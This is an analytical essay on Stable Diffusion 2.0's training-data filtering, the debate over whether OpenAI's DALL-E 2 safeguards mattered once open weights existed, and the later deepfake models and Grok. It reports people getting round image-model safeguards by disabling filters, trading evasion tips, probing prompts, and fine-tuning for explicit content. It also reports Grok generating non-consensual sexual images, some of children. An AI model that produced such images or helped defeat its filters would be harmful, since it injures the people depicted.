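Stability AI released version 2.0 on 24 November 2022, this time on its own pages and with its own name on the licence. To make explicit images harder to produce, it filtered the training data, which is harder to undo than a separate safety filter. It used LAION's classifier, which scores each image from 0 to 1, and set the cut-off at 0.1, which it called conservative. OpenAI had filtered DALL-E 2's training data in much the same way.

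Mostaque told users on Discord that Stability AI had to block either images of children or pornography, because a model that could generate both was likely to lead to disaster, as Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*. The first version had come out three months earlier without this protection.

Many users objected. "They have nerfed the model," one wrote on Reddit, according to Creative Bloq, and another argued that users should decide whether to make explicit content. Others were upset that they could no longer imitate particular artists. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) singled out Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name people had added to prompts to get more impressive pictures.

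Artists' names in prompts no longer had the same effect in version 2.0. The Decoder's *stable diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* explained that Stability AI had not removed specific artists from the training data. Mostaque said the change came from the way the new model processed prompts. Version 2.0 replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a different text encoder, trained with LAION's involvement. Meyer thought the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits, which is plausible, but Mostaque was reluctant to discuss it.

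Mostaque also told critics that they could fine-tune version 2.0 on explicit images. Filtering the training data made misuse harder, since someone now had to collect images and train the model on them, but once one person had done so, others could use the result.

Users who disliked version 2.0 could also keep using version 1. Stability AI had trained the new model from scratch as a separate file, so publishing it did not change the copies of version 1 that people already had. Those copies ran offline and did not depend on Stability AI or CompVis. Deleting the original download page would not have removed them or the models that people had fine-tuned from them. Stability AI could withdraw a model from its own servers, and it later stopped offering versions 1 and 2 there.

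## Did staged access still matter once an open model existed?

From 22 August 2022, anyone OpenAI had banned or kept waiting could download Stable Diffusion and make similar pictures at home. OpenAI kept the DALL-E 2 waitlist for another five weeks and its content rules after that. Critics disagreed about whether these restrictions still protected anyone. Some thought OpenAI had helped cause the problem by announcing DALL-E 2 at all, while Emad Mostaque of Stability AI thought such restrictions were wrong in principle.

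### Whether the open model made OpenAI's limits pointless

In KQED's *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at UC Berkeley, said OpenAI had designed its safeguards thoughtfully but that they "in some ways don't matter anymore". His lab had got Stable Diffusion running in about an hour. OpenAI's rules bound only its customers, and Farid thought the model with the fewest rules would determine how much harm people could do.

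Farid said Stable Diffusion had "zero guardrails". It had a licence and a safety filter, but users could ignore the licence and switch off the filter, so he was close to right about people willing to install it. His argument is weaker for people who just want a picture quickly. In October 2023, 4chan users wrote a guide to making racist propaganda with AI. According to Fortune (2023), they listed Stable Diffusion as an option, but wrote that most people were using DALL-E 3, a later OpenAI model, and linked to Microsoft's Bing as the "quick method". The hosted model's filters failed to stop them, and an anonymous guide is poor evidence of what most people did. Still, the guide suggests that such filters matter even when an open model is available, because many people who want to cause harm choose the most convenient tool.

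OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release, and some people suggest that the release forced the decision. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI credited stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse. Outsiders could not check this explanation, but OpenAI was already moving towards open access and had begun inviting a million people in July, a month before Stable Diffusion came out.

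Competition mattered to some of OpenAI's staff even before that. Miles Brundage told Vox during the preview that some researchers were excited to release DALL-E 2 because they saw "that others were catching up". Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), in the chapter *Hello, ChatGPT*, attributes the wide release to Altman's long-held belief in getting products to users quickly. Olson describes rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spurring OpenAI on before it launched ChatGPT a few months later, but gives no such role to Stable Diffusion. Abran Maldonado, a community liaison for OpenAI, thought the company loosened its rules because users had complained about them. Stable Diffusion may have added to the pressure, but the only evidence that it forced OpenAI's decision is the timing.

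### What OpenAI's limits still did

The best evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked comes from three of its critics at MIT, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew. Their paper, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* (2022), lists ten measures OpenAI took, including filtering the training data and banning users. They wrote that these seemed "very successful", and that they knew of no clear case in which someone had got DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive images. Reddit users who tried to make pornography with prompts such as "transparent swimsuit" reported failing, and OpenAI often banned them.

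Casper and colleagues had no reason to flatter OpenAI, which makes their concession more credible. But they relied on anecdotes, and people who got past the filters may have kept quiet. OpenAI's rules also covered much more than pornography. At a Washington Post reporter's request, Maldonado asked DALL-E 2 for a news-style photograph of protesters outside the Capitol on 6 January 2021. DALL-E 2 produced one, including red hats, without a warning, according to *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*. The filters seem to have worked better against pornography than against political fakes.

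OpenAI also learned from the preview. Early users flagged biased and sensitive images, and OpenAI used these reports to design and test its July change to how DALL-E 2 depicted people, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. But much of what it learned was about running filters and bans on its own servers, and that was little help with a model running on someone's home computer.

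Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, worried that an open model could also weaken the controls on a hosted version. In *Unstable Diffusion*, Gupta (2022) described Reddit users trading tips on making better sexual images, avoiding safety controls and saving models in case their Discord server was shut down. People could practise such tricks on the open version, where nobody would ban them. The risk was plausible, but Gupta gave no example of anyone carrying a trick over to a hosted model.

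OpenAI's rules may also have covered only a small share of AI images. Stability AI's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* attributed up to 80% of them to Stable Diffusion. The company had an interest in a high figure, and the figure may include images from websites that ran the model behind their own filters. Even so, OpenAI's safeguards could protect people only from harmful uses of DALL-E 2.

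### Whether announcing DALL-E 2 invited copies

Casper and colleagues mainly objected that OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible and published many details of how it worked. In their view, a successful demonstration helps others raise money for a similar model, even if the original developer reveals nothing about its methods. Less than five months after the DALL-E 2 paper, anyone could download a comparable model with weak safeguards. Casper and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's precautions had failed, and that OpenAI and Stability AI shared responsibility for the harm.

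They accepted that someone would probably have eventually built a model capable of such images, but "not this soon". A delay would have given lawmakers and safety researchers more time. They thought regulators should focus on the companies that develop a technology first, because there are few of them and copying is much easier than inventing.

The dates do not fit the word "copycat" well. Rombach and colleagues had published latent diffusion, with code and weights, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Casper and colleagues also called Midjourney a copy of DALL-E 2, but Holz's team had already been testing it for months when OpenAI made the announcement. Craiyon is a better example of what Casper and colleagues feared, since Dayma built it to imitate OpenAI's first DALL-E.

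OpenAI may still have sped up Stable Diffusion by attracting attention and money to the field. Casper and colleagues wrote that Stability AI had confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a main source of inspiration. But training Stable Diffusion took just over 250 high-end chips for about a month and cost around $600,000, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Many companies could have afforded that, and the method was already public. If OpenAI had kept quiet, an open model would probably have come out later, more likely by months than by years.

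Casper and colleagues also complained that OpenAI's report on the model's risks barely discussed copying. They found only a remark that DALL-E 2 might accelerate both good and bad uses of image generation, and missed a more direct warning that Vox had quoted from the same document. OpenAI wrote that even if the preview did no direct harm, it "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". In that warning, OpenAI did not say how likely this was or what it would do about it, so the complaint that it treated copying too lightly is still fair. It is also harder to excuse the company for ignoring the risk, because it had foreseen it and put it in writing.

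One reader objected in the comments that if OpenAI had held back, someone else would have built the model, and that keeping such models off the internet would take intrusive controls. Casper and colleagues replied that they did not want government bans, and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could use its existing powers. They also repeated that a delay would have been worthwhile. Neither side had evidence of how long the delay would have been.

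The same reader asked whether these models harmed something like 100 people a year. Casper and colleagues cited a study that found about 15,000 deepfakes online in 2019. That figure counts deepfakes rather than victims and predates these models, so it shows that the abuse already existed but not how much the models added to it.

Other readers defended the benefits of image generators, in which Casper and colleagues had seen little social value beyond entertainment. One pointed out that someone in the 1910s could have dismissed film in the same way, and another wanted pictures to replace slides full of text. A commenter on *OpenAI developed DALLE-2 to be safe. Then StabilityAI made an open-source copycat*, a shorter version of the essay, added that free software helps artists who cannot afford paid tools. Casper and colleagues liked the idea of using the models in education, but thought a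 model trained on a narrower set of pictures could do this with less risk.

Other objections concerned whether to restrict the tool or its use. One reader noted that people use cameras for sex crimes, yet society does not restrict cameras for that reason. Another wanted to criminalise making deepfake pornography rather than limit the technology. Casper and colleagues said they would accept rules on use if someone could enforce them, and wanted developers to delay powerful models until then. Such rules are hard to enforce when a model is open, because nobody can see what people make on their own computers.

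### Mostaque's case for openness

Mostaque objected to a few companies deciding what everyone else could make. In Olson's August 2022 column, which the Taipei Times carried, he rejected control by "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". He expected 99% of users to have good intentions. He argued that fake images were increasing anyway and that people would learn to stop trusting pictures.

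Even if Mostaque was right about the 99%, the remaining 1% of the 1.5 million people who had used DreamStudio by October would be 15,000 people, any one of whom could make thousands of images. Learning to distrust pictures also does little for the victim of a sexual fake, which can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

Mostaque's argument about access was better. Smith (2023), in *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*, reported that people in Ukraine could not use ChatGPT. Mostaque said that if OpenAI were the only company offering an image model, a whole country under attack could lose access to such tools. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made it hard to offer its services there in a way that fitted its mission, and that it was trying to reach more of those countries. A company that controls access can shut out harmless users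 too. That is a good reason to want several providers, but they could be competing hosted services that don't publish their weights.

In Stability AI's *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*, Mostaque also argued to the US Senate that open models would improve safety by letting the public check how they work. Farid's experience supports him. Google had refused to let Farid use Imagen even for forensic research, but he could study Stable Diffusion freely.

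Olson agreed that large technology companies should not be the only gatekeepers, but objected to calling Stable Diffusion's release "democratizing AI". She wrote that democracy depends on governance, and that there was little sign of oversight for the model. Stability AI also had a commercial interest in openness, since it planned to give the model away and charge companies for a hosted service. It raised $101 million from investors in October 2022.

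### Anna Eshoo's letter to the White House

In a September 2022 letter reproduced by Vote Smart, Democratic Representative Anna Eshoo of California asked the US National Security Advisor and the White House science office to act against "unsafe" releases like Stable Diffusion's. Eshoo wrote that people had used the model to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women and pornography of real people. She thought some had probably also made sexual images of children, but acknowledged that nobody could know the extent of it. She noted that DALL-E 2 blocked many of these kinds of images.

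Eshoo accused Stability AI of taking no visible steps to prevent misuse before the release. That was an overstatement, since she mentioned the licence and the safety filter later in the same letter. She also quoted Mostaque telling Discord users who wanted offensive images to "make it on your own GPUs [graphics chips] when the model is released". Eshoo took this as advice on how to misuse the model. Mostaque may mainly have wanted to keep such images off his company's servers, but he clearly expected people to make them.

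Eshoo suggested using export controls, which already restrict the spread of some technical data with both civilian and military uses. It was too late for Stable Diffusion, because people around the world had already downloaded it. Its makers were also in Germany and Britain, so it is unclear how far American controls could have reached them. The proposal made more sense for future models. According to DataGuidance, Eshoo wrote again in October, this time about AI and biological risks.

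Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the image-generation company WOMBO.ai, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) that the law should punish people who misuse a general-purpose tool rather than restrict the tool itself, as it does with Photoshop. Developers had already built many new products on Stable Diffusion, and he feared that early restrictions would stifle this work.

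Punishing misuse requires effective laws and identifiable culprits. In 2022 the United States had no federal law against distributing deepfakes. California had two deepfake laws, but Farid told KQED that they required proof of intent to harm and were no use against someone in another country. Khurana's approach would have left most victims with little protection at the time.

### Deepfake models and Grok

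By the end of 2024, people could download tens of thousands of models made to depict particular real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. The 34,439 models they found had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. One user had uploaded 975 of them. Some targets were barely famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

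Hawkins and colleagues then examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They labelled the versions by hand from their names and descriptions, and found just over 2,000 meant to depict a real person, 96% of them women. Most such models use low-rank adaptation, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

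For ethical reasons, the team made no images with the models, so they could not confirm how people used them. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai bans sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The count also leaves out models that people kept or shared privately. Hawkins was working at Google DeepMind, which develops competing closed models, though the counts come from data on public websites.

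These findings support Farid's worry, because OpenAI's rules did nothing to stop people from fine-tuning an open model. It is less clear from them whether a delay in 2022 would have helped much. Much of the growth in Civitai uploads came two years after Stable Diffusion's release, with a jump in August 2024, when Flux came out.

It is also hard to tell how much abuse open weights added, since people had made sexual fakes with Photoshop and earlier deepfake software for years. Hawkins and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the number of explicit deepfake images rose 87% from 2022 to 2023, but a rise after Stable Diffusion's release does not prove that open models caused it. The better evidence is how much easier fakes became to make. Casper and colleagues pointed out that older methods took many pictures of the victim, a lot of time or real skill.

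Websites that share open models can still limit their spread. Hawkins and colleagues found 799 versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai that were made to depict real people, but only 11 on Hugging Face, which bans content that depicts people without their consent. The two sites attract different users, so the rules may explain only part of the gap. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make sexual images of children.

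A company that hosts its own model may still control it poorly. In January 2026 Representative Zoe Lofgren said that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had generated thousands of non-consensual sexual images, some of them of children, at the request of users on the social network X. In her remarks, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she did not say how the images were counted. Grok ran on xAI's servers, so the company could have blocked such requests, as OpenAI had tried to do with DALL-E 2.
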